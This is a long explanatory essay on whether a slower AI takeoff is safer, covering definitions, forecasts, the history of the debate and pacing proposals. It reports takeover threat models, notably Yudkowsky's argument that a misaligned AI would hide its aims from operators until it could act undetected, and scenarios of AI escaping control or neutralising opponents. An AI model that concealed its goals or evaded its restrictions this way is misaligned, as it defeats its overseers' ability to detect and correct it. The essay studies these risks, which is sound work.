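# Is a slower AI takeoff safer? The case for it, the replies to its critics, and attempts to weigh the total risk

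## What is takeoff speed, and why is it disputed whether slower is safer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human experts at AI research to far exceeding humans in nearly every field. The shorter this period is, the faster the takeoff. Many researchers think a slower takeoff is safer because people have more time to notice problems and respond to them. Others reply that the extra time brings its own dangers. The dispute now bears on policy. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

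### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds, but there is no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

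Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) roughly quantifies "much better" as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Most of this debate is about a catastrophe in which humans irreversibly lose control to systems that pursue other goals. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that this danger rises with capability because a more capable model is more likely to have goals nobody intended and is better able to escape control.

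Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, the successor does the same work better, and the next improvement comes sooner. This feedback is the main reason to expect a quick takeoff. In Gan's numerical scenario, an AI at the end of takeoff does research ten times as fast as one at the start, on the same number of chips, so capability rises slowly at first and quickly later.

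But good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which slows progress. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations modeled both effects. They isolated gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, after AI has taken over all AI research, and tracked how long AI took to double its speed-up of that research. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of runs, the doublings got shorter, which is the condition for an explosive takeoff from better taste alone. Growth in the supply of chips speeds up progress in either case.

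Some of this feedback is already happening. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, assessed the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic in late 2026. Using that assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7 compared with the historical rate. This is not yet takeoff as defined above, because human researchers still matter. But the start of takeoff will be hard to pinpoint, because recursive self-improvement has no fixed moment at which it begins, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

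### Three ways of measuring speed

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but complains that both terms are vague. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorted takeoffs into three bands. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, summarises them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The bands are hard to apply because there is no agreed sign that takeoff has started or finished.

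Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses economic statistics instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At a more familiar 3 percent, doubling takes more than two decades. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history, and growth would then speed up further.

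Anyone can check the test against published figures, but its weakness is that output can lag far behind technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this objection by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part is 1 percent of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest doesn't grow. (In late 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year.) If total output starts at 100, it rises to 103, 115, 163 and 355 over the next four years. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by less than two thirds over the four years before that. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

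The AI Futures Project measures the time between two levels of AI ability. The first is the Automated Coder, which the project's August 2026 forecast update describes as an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human AI researchers unnecessary, comes between the two. These milestones are more precise than "AGI" and are closely related to the feedback that drives takeoff. They are also harder for outsiders to observe than economic output, since a company could reach one months before the public saw the system.

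The figure now cited for the length of this interval is a year and a half. It comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it only "for the sake of example", alongside a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed. Gan builds a model on the figure and calls it an estimate, although the source does not.

The project's actual forecasts are wider. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three. TED-AI comes before superintelligence, so the step to TED-AI should be somewhat shorter. The August 2026 update lengthened the forecast takeoff a little, because the model now accounts for the training runs that a company must complete before better software yields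 a better AI.

Then in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the forecaster, of arriving before 2028. If no company had an Automated Coder when they wrote, a TED-AI before 2028 would follow the Automated Coder by less than fourteen months. Taken together, the forecasts seem to point to an interval of roughly one to two years, with real chances of a few months or of many years. They assume that nobody deliberately slows down. They are also less reliable than forecasts of when takeoff will start. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the project's model less on takeoff speeds than on dates.

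The three measures can classify the same future differently. A takeoff of eighteen months is moderate by Bostrom's bands but probably fast by Christiano's test, because if superintelligence soon brought one-year doublings, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. The use of "slow" has also drifted. In the view Cotra labels "slow", the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which is Bostrom's moderate band. So two people who disagree about whether a slow takeoff is safe may be imagining periods whose lengths differ by a factor of ten or more.

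On any of these measures, a slower takeoff lasts longer but doesn't necessarily start later. Speed is also separate from the size of the jumps between successive systems and from the number of projects that share the lead.

### The case for slower takeoff and the charges against it

A slower takeoff is supposed to be safer for four reasons. Developers get more chances to see a system fail, find the cause and fix it before a much stronger system arrives. There is more time for warning shots, which are visible, survivable failures that show a larger danger is possible. Governments, companies and other institutions can respond with rules, inspections and agreements while these still make a difference. And researchers get more time with AI systems that are strong enough to help with safety work but not yet strong enough to take control.

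Defenders of slower takeoff have four charges to answer:

- AI matters earlier. If superintelligence is due on a given date, a longer takeoff has to begin sooner, so powerful AI reaches a world that has had less time to prepare.
- Dangerous AI spreads to more actors. A longer takeoff gives rival companies, other states and criminals time to reach each dangerous level too; Gan, citing the AI Futures Project, reports that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress halted.
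- People get used to rising risk. When each system is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single step looks like the place to stop.
- Humans lose influence gradually, without any takeover. Work, decisions and power can pass to AI systems bit by bit, and Mowshowitz expects the loss of our ability to change course to be gradual in any case.

Several of these objections start from the same facts as the mechanisms said to make a slower takeoff safer. On Cotra's slow view, AI visibly changes the physical world before it can automate all of science. Defenders of slower takeoff will call this early warning while critics call it early disruption, and both can be right. How much protection do people get from the added months? Gan treats this as the central question, because extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does so.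 A short delay adds a lot of safety if the research is productive, but if it is weak, the extra months mostly prolong exposure to systems that nobody has made safe.

### "Slower is safer" and "slowing is safer"

The phrase "slower takeoff is safer" covers two claims. The first is that a world where the step from expert-level AI research to superintelligence takes ten years is more likely to survive than one where it takes six months. The second is that a law, a treaty or a company's decision to hold back would reduce the danger in our own world.

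The answers can differ because it matters why a takeoff is slow. On the view Cotra describes, takeoff is slow because AI cannot improve itself very far without also automating the factories, machines and chip production it depends on. Every large gain in AI power would then require large, visible construction. A government that slows AI by decree gains time but not that protection, because anyone who breaks the rule can still advance quickly.

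It also matters who slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which alarming episodes persuade the US government that AI development is out of control. Analysts insist that if America slows or regulates AI alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, thinks slowing would help somewhat even without a deal, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. How much it would help depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American work, which a comparison of fast and slow worlds doesn't measure.

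Policies also differ in when they add time. A pause before anyone has an Automated Coder delays the start of takeoff but may leave its length unchanged. The AI Futures Project defines pacing in terms of when AIs above a given level are developed, so the term covers this kind of delay as well as a longer takeoff. Even during takeoff, the project expects that a rule limiting AI research to a fixed share of a company's computing power would add most of its time at relatively low levels of capability. The project would prefer to add time later, when moving too quickly is most dangerous and AI systems are most able to help.

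Someone can believe that a slower takeoff is safer and still oppose efforts to slow AI down, for instance because they expect only the careful developers to comply. Someone else might doubt that a naturally slow takeoff is any safer, because many actors would have dangerous AI by the end of it, and still favour a negotiated slowdown, because an agreement could bring inspections and limits on who may build such systems. Expecting a fast takeoff can also be a reason to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano argued in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

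## How did the view that slower takeoff is safer develop?

In 2014, AI safety researchers were mostly preparing for a fast takeoff. They hoped for a slow one, but few people had asked how much better it would be.

### Preparing for a fast takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the main reasons to expect a fast takeoff. He defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He expected the effort to rise as AI neared human level, first because success would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI would do more and more of the work. The difficulty might fall at the same time, since a project could buy more hardware or let its system read the whole internet. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and years was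 likely, though he didn't rule out a slower one.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collected several doubts about a fast takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, which people improve in many different places, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Grace questioned how much extra effort speeds up progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little connection between funding and progress. This is only one example, and it doesn't cover research that AI does by itself.

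If Bostrom was right about speed, people could do little once takeoff began. In a takeoff of minutes or days, he wrote, our fate would depend on preparations already in place. Over months or years, people could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. Only a takeoff lasting decades or centuries would let them try one approach after another, train experts and negotiate treaties.

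But Bostrom didn't conclude that slower is simply safer. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that a single power ends up in charge of the world, and he thought such a power might prevent later wars and technology races. He also doubted that people would learn much during takeoff. He thought controlling a superintelligence would take foresight and theory, because direct experience of an intelligence explosion would come too late to help. So he argued mainly for a later takeoff rather than a longer one, to give researchers more time to work out the theory beforehand.

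### Push for slow, work on fast

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, published in August 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, took up the neglected question of which takeoff speed is more desirable. They called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades, and they gave three reasons to prefer a slow one.

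During a slow takeoff, safety researchers could study AI systems similar to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Nobody in 2014 knew what form advanced AI would take, so much of the research done then might turn out to be useless.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected concern to spread through society during a slower takeoff, until safety work attracted as much support as work on climate change, or more. They guessed that this could produce hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Adding people helps less with some research, because each result builds on an earlier one. They thought the quantity of work would outweigh this problem, and a longer takeoff would also leave time for more steps in sequence.

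Finally, power would probably stay more dispersed, because the first developer might license its AI to many users and competitors would have time to catch up. The two authors weren't sure that this is good overall, but dispersed power would preserve something like the present balance for a while and make the world depend less on any one system. Depending less on one system matters if an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to turn on its makers.

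They then advised people to push towards a slow takeoff whenever they have the chance, but to direct today's safety research at a fast one, even though this sounds contradictory.

A researcher choosing a topic has little influence over the speed of takeoff, and should ask where an extra year of work would reduce risk most. Suppose researchers will complete 100 years of work in total if takeoff is fast and 10,000 if it is slow, and that each doubling of the total lowers the risk by the same amount. One more year increases the total by 1 percent in the fast case and 0.01 percent in the slow case, so it lowers the risk about a hundred times as much if takeoff is fast. On these made-up numbers, it is better to work on fast takeoff even if it has only a 2 percent chance of happening. But someone choosing a strategy shouldn't take a fast takeoff for granted, because the choice may change the odds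 of one.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated this with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Safety researchers had argued against building it because it would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But that opacity might also make it hard for the system to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because a slow takeoff looked so much better, they suggested that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic route. They also worried that safety researchers who kept drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage someone to build it.

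The research half of the advice depends on how hard alignment is. If even 100 years of work would fall far short, one more year achieves nothing, and researchers would do better to help in the slow-takeoff case. When a reader raised this, the reply was that nobody had robust arguments about the difficulty, so the adjustment should be modest. The essay also left open how likely a slow takeoff was. If it was very unlikely, pushing for one might waste effort.

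### From hope to forecast

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that slow takeoff was more likely than fast takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have one that is a little less intelligent. That AI would speed up economic growth almost as much and give its owners almost as much military power. The same reasoning applies to the version before it, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed, rather than in a world much like that of 2018 where one project was suddenly about to pull ahead.

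This thinking is behind Christiano's test based on economic growth. He imagined AI that could bring growth of perhaps 50 percent a year, followed by AI that could bring 100 percent, and expected the second to arrive years after the first, rather than months or decades.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but nothing like our technology, which suggests that a modest improvement in design can produce an enormous leap in ability. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when it isn't being selected for. AI developers work directly on making AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to improve more steadily.

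If Christiano was right, several of the benefits that Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped for would come by default. People would see that AI would transform the world before it could destroy them, and they would have some time to experiment with safety methods and policies. But he warned that all this would take only a few years and that an unprepared world could easily fail. He was not certain of his forecast either, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

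*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's essay, points out that his "slow" takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view. Bostrom expected new treaties and newly trained experts only if takeoff took decades. Anyone who expects those benefits from a takeoff of three or four years needs a separate argument that people could achieve them so much faster.

One early reader of Christiano's essay also saw a disadvantage in dispersed power. After a fast takeoff, a single well-aligned AI would only have to stop humans from building a dangerous one. In a slow takeoff, there would probably be several competing superintelligences, some of them misaligned, and the aligned ones would have to keep up with the misaligned ones while staying safe.

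### Would people use the time?

By 2020 people in the field generally treated slow takeoff as safer. A survey of the arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum that year concluded that slow takeoff was probably better on the whole, but not clearly so.

The most interesting argument in the survey was that a fast takeoff might give people a clearer moment to check for danger than a slow one. Scientists once worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and there were later fears that experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might cause a global catastrophe. Both times, experts investigated and found no serious danger, and the work went ahead. Each case had a clear threshold, such as switching on the collider, so people could demand an answer before anyone crossed it. A fast takeoff might have a similar threshold. In a slow takeoff, the danger would mount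 gradually, as it does with climate change, and researchers might take each small step without reassessing the risk.

Two cases are weak evidence, and according to the survey, it is uncertain that either project would have stopped if the experts had been less confident. The comparison also assumes that outsiders can tell which AI project is about to take off. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, they might notice nothing until it was over.

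Twenty small steps, each with an independent 2 percent chance of disaster, add up to a total risk of about a third. The author still thought that engineers moving in small steps were more likely to catch a problem in time, because each new system would resemble one they already understood.

Whether they catch it depends partly on what people learn from experience. They might come to see AI as they see nuclear power, as something that obviously needs extensive safeguards, perhaps after a serious accident. The author found it more plausible that years of harmless use would make every warning sound alarmist, and that a society dependent on AI would refuse to cut back. People may also stop checking a system as they come to trust it, just as hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums.

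Takeoff could also damage the institutions that are supposed to respond to it. If AI caused mass unemployment well before it became superhuman, there might be serious unrest, and policies prepared years earlier might no longer fit. The author therefore disagreed with the advice to concentrate almost entirely on fast takeoff. A slow takeoff helps only if institutions are competent enough to use the extra time, and building that competence also takes preparation.

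### Would weaker AI give a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked Christiano's forecast. On 14 September 2021 he went through the essay almost line by line, then argued about it with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker AI will come before a superintelligent one, but denies that its effects will be only slightly weaker. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, but it produced far less power. Similarly, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI technology yet broke the trend in playing strength.

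Yudkowsky argued that even a very capable AI might barely affect the economy. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one faster would change little. He mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone.

His argument about concealment matters most for safety. An AI with dangerous goals that could hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would be caught. It could act once it was confident of hiding everything, so its operators may never see a failure 95 percent as bad as the eventual one. A somewhat weaker AI might learn to avoid whatever its operators object to, and they would probably take this as good news.

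The two also disagreed about the chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that evolution needed relatively few genetic changes to turn an ape into a species that could build nuclear power plants. Whatever evolution was selecting for, this suggests that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once. Christiano's argument explains why AI might not repeat the jump but doesn't rule it out, and it is hard to estimate the probability from a single case.

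Some of Yudkowsky's criticism applies even if takeoff is slow. Christiano had written that by the time incredibly powerful AI appeared, everyone would probably be "freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed out that Covid had alarmed people too, but US regulators kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries didn't scramble to build more factories once they had most of their vaccines. He suspected that people who worry about AI were imagining that the public would react as they would. If he was right, the hundreds of times more safety work that Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped for is less likely to happen.

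Events since then haven't settled the matter. The AI that now speeds up research at Anthropic is the sort of intermediate system that Christiano expected. But Yudkowsky also sketched a scenario in which AI helps with research inside a company before anything dramatic happens outside, and the two accounts differ most about what comes next.

### More than one problem to solve

By 2023 OpenAI favoured a slow takeoff that starts soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* was an attempt to make the strongest case for that position. The argument was still mostly about keeping control of AI.

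In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject as too narrow the view that everything depends on alignment, with humanity either losing control for good or getting an aligned superintelligence that solves all its other problems. They argue that AI that can do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, the ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Alignment alone wouldn't settle these, since an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could, for example, help a dictator.

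They say some of these problems can't wait for a superintelligence to solve them, because the problem arrives, or the chance to act on it disappears, too early. For instance, a small group might seize power using AI well short of superintelligence, and it would then be too late to ask a better system how to prevent it.

Bostrom had made a related point in 2014, that if everything sped up by the same factor, nothing important would change. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up. If technology advances ten times as fast but parliaments work at their usual pace, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after twenty years' worth of technical change at the old rate.

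So there is a reason to want a slower takeoff even if alignment is easy. But a slower takeoff also postpones the help that an aligned superintelligence could give with the problems that can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should start preparing now. In a March 2025 forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly take over should concentrate on preventing that, if necessary by preventing superintelligence, but he didn't think the case was so stark.

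### From forecast to proposal

Someone who expects a slow takeoff has good reason to prepare for one but less reason to slow anything down. If forecasts suggest that takeoff would otherwise last only a year or two, people who want it to last longer have to find a way to lengthen it.

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended pushing for a slow takeoff, but they mainly discussed which kinds of AI to build and which ideas to publicise. After the 2025 dispute over Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2026 proposals for pacing focused instead on governments and international agreements. Christiano made a similar shift. In 2018 he thought takeoff would probably be slow without anyone arranging it, but by November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he was calling for a pause.

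## Which claims about takeoff are really about speed?

The case for lengthening takeoff needs arguments about its length, but much of the debate is really about three other things: when takeoff starts (timelines), how large the jumps are between one AI system and the next (continuity), and how many projects share the lead (polarity). These tend to go together with speed, so it is easy to credit or blame speed for their effects. For instance, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists as an advantage of fast takeoff that whoever has the first AI to take off will control the whole process. But fast and slow takeoffs could each have one leader or several.

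### Four variables that come apart

Takeoff can be fast without any big jump. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett (2019) calls takeoff continuous if AI progress roughly follows past trends, so that no project suddenly produces an AI far more competent than any before it. One of his examples is the GAN, a kind of image generator. GANs made crude black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each paper improved only a little on the last and used more computing power, but the papers came in quick succession.

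Barnett argues that recursive self-improvement is compatible with this. A feedback loop makes growth compound, but economies also compound, usually without sudden leaps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which slopes continuously but is still too steep to ski down safely. The comparison describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

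A slow takeoff can have one dominant project. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued this by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. He thought a 30-year lead in technology was probably a decisive strategic advantage then, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. If a slow AI takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common today.

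In January 2021 he withdrew a key step in the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose each project makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is 300 discoveries ahead, which is three years' work. If everyone then works ten times as fast and the gap is still 300, a rival can close it in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader has to widen the gap to 3,000. It can do that by making discoveries in-house and keeping them secret, but if nine tenths of the new ideas it uses are public, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does.

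Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagined it taking over a government through lobbying and activism rather than winning a war. The 30 percent figure is his own judgment, not a result of the model, but the model does show why a takeoff's length alone doesn't determine polarity. A longer takeoff gives rivals more time, but whether they catch up depends on who does the research and how well those researchers keep it secret.

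The length of a takeoff doesn't determine when it starts either. A ten-year takeoff could run from 2028 to 2038 or from 2045 to 2055. The two are equally slow, but governments would have about a year to prepare for the first and eighteen years for the second. According to Sarma and colleagues, expert views allow for both combinations. Some people who expect AGI very soon could still expect gradual progress afterwards. Others think that AGI needs new methods and will arrive between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, followed by a gradual takeoff.

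Governments could also delay superintelligence on purpose. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, describes the AI Futures Project's plan to delay it until 2040, in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to prevent a race.

### How "slow" can mean "sooner"

In 2018 Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI will change the world more, and sooner. This follows if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. On Christiano's view, weaker AI will have been transforming the economy for years by then, whereas on the fast view it does little before that date. So someone who comes to expect a slow takeoff, but still expects superintelligence on the same date, should expect the world to change earlier than they had thought.

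When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky called the wording disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. He pointed out that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how AI ability grows, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. On the graph he would draw, the slow takeoff begins a little before the fast one peaks, and peaks later. The two men described similar curves but lined them up differently.

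The word "slow" caused confusion for years. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon (2024), who posts on the forum LessWrong, complains that people use "slow" to mean smooth. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. But smooth progress might reach superintelligence earlier, because each AI could help build the next from the beginning, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, and complains more strongly that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do. Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or "soft" and "hard".

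These words have problems too. One comment on Raemon's post objects that a smooth takeoff can be very short, even if it is a long way off. Suppose that the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34. It might be decades before anyone can train either, but superintelligence needs only about 3.3 times as much computing power. Sarma and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, developers would go from one to the other in less than a year without any unusual jump.

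Another commenter notes that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and recommends that people name a starting point, an end point and the number of years between them.

### Same start or same finish?

Illustrative dates make the downsides of a longer takeoff easier to see. Suppose takeoff would begin in January 2032 and end in superintelligence a year later. There are two simple ways to stretch it to four years. Takeoff could still begin in 2032, with superintelligence arriving in 2036, or it could begin in 2029, with superintelligence still arriving in 2033. The table counts preparation time from January 2027.

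| | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence arrives | Preparation before takeoff | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 2032 | 2033 | 5 years | 1 year |
| Slower, same start | 2032 | 2036 | 5 years | 4 years |
| Slower, same finish | 2029 | 2033 | 2 years | 4 years |

If the slower takeoff starts at the same time as the faster one, nobody loses any preparation time, but superintelligence and any good it would do come three years later. If both finish at the same time, the slower takeoff brings powerful AI three years earlier, when the world has had two years to prepare instead of five. The objection that a slower takeoff makes AI matter too early applies only when the finish is the same.

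Even there, the three years become part of the takeoff, when people can still prepare for superintelligence. If a year of preparation during takeoff is worth *w* times as much as a year beforehand, the fast takeoff gives 5 + *w* units of preparation and the slower one with the same finish gives 2 + 4*w*, which is more whenever *w* is above 1. The slower takeoff with the same start gives 5 + 4*w*, which is more than the fast takeoff gives for any positive *w*.

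*w* may be well above 1 for technical safety research, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought might be several times more valuable once researchers could study systems like the dangerous ones. But *w* may be below 1 for a treaty that countries need in place before the first dangerous system exists. So the charge is strongest for preparations that people can't make once takeoff is under way.

This sum doesn't include the danger during takeoff. In both of the slower cases, powerful AI exists for four years before superintelligence arrives, compared with one year in the fast case. Objections to that longer exposure apply whichever date stays fixed.

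In Yudkowsky's graph, the slow takeoff might begin in mid-2032, when the fast one is half over, and end in mid-2036. People would then have six more months to prepare before takeoff and three more years during it.

The right comparison depends on the question. A rule that slows AI research after takeoff has begun is a same-start case, because the start date has already passed. But when asking whether naturally slow takeoffs are safer, we can't assume that either date stays fixed, because whatever makes takeoff slow may also change when it begins. And according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI wanted AGI soon in the hope of a slow takeoff, which meant choosing a date and a speed together.

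### Growth and physical technology as measures

All these comparisons need an agreed measure of takeoff. Christiano's test uses economic growth, but Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth is a poor guide to how much time people have to act. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come years before growth speeds up.

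AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but different abilities might lead to each, with different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. Speeding up the world economy may take years of designing products and building factories, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is very imperfect and that growth might speed up first. He needs only the weaker claim that the two events can be years apart.

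He gives two scenarios in which the economic test goes wrong. In the first, new technology takes years to spread, and growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without stopping at 30. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though everyone is already worried about AI and there have been plenty of small failures to learn from. In the second, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents. But because it is expensive and has to get more computing power and overcome the restrictions placed on it, the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though people had little time to respond.

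Small differences in growth can also change the test's result. Replying to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano considered a case in which AI output triples every year and is added to human output. Takeoff is then almost exactly on the line between fast and slow. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to equal human output, which also roughly doubles the total. If human output grows a little too, takeoff counts as slow. In the same reply, he raised his chance of a fast takeoff by his own test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but almost all of that was in cases close to the line.

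Kokotajlo would rather call a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold before the point of no return: smaller failures come first (warning shots), the AI systems differ from one another, people are widely alarmed, many projects share the progress, and the world is already changing fast in strange ways. This definition is closer to what people care about, but it is a bad one for judging whether slower is safer. If a takeoff must have warning shots and widespread alarm to count as slow, the claim that slower is safer becomes true almost by definition. That doesn't address critics' doubt that extra time would bring about these conditions.

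Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past 20 years. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into each calendar year.

On the fast view, physical technology improves little during the months when AI is improving itself, then advances by centuries within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, physical technology is already speeding up before 2028 and transforms the world over the following years. Cotra thinks most people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe hold a third view, that there will be no takeoff at all and AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

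All three views start from the same date, so the comparison shows how much people who agree on timelines can still disagree about what happens next. Cotra suspects that this is now the main disagreement. Even people who aren't very worried about AI often expect AGI within five or ten years, but they think it will take far longer to transform the physical world. If they are right, a six-month lead in AI gives a country a modest advantage, but if the fast view is right, the same lead could put it centuries ahead in weapons technology. Slowing down would then be well worth it to get a year or two with the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200.

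This seems plausible to me, but Cotra offers it as a suspicion and doesn't support it with a survey. Some of the disagreement may also be about what words mean.

Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines tend to mean something weaker by "AGI". Measuring takeoff from that weaker system makes it look longer, even if the dates of events don't change.

Sarma and colleagues separate how fast AI improves from how fast it spreads through the economy, which would also split the disagreement in two. Someone could expect superintelligence inside a laboratory by 2030 but little change outside it for decades. That would be a fast takeoff in ability but hardly any takeoff on Cotra's measure. Kokotajlo's objection to GDP applies here too, since people could pass the point of no return before physical technology speeds up.

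### Which arguments depend on speed

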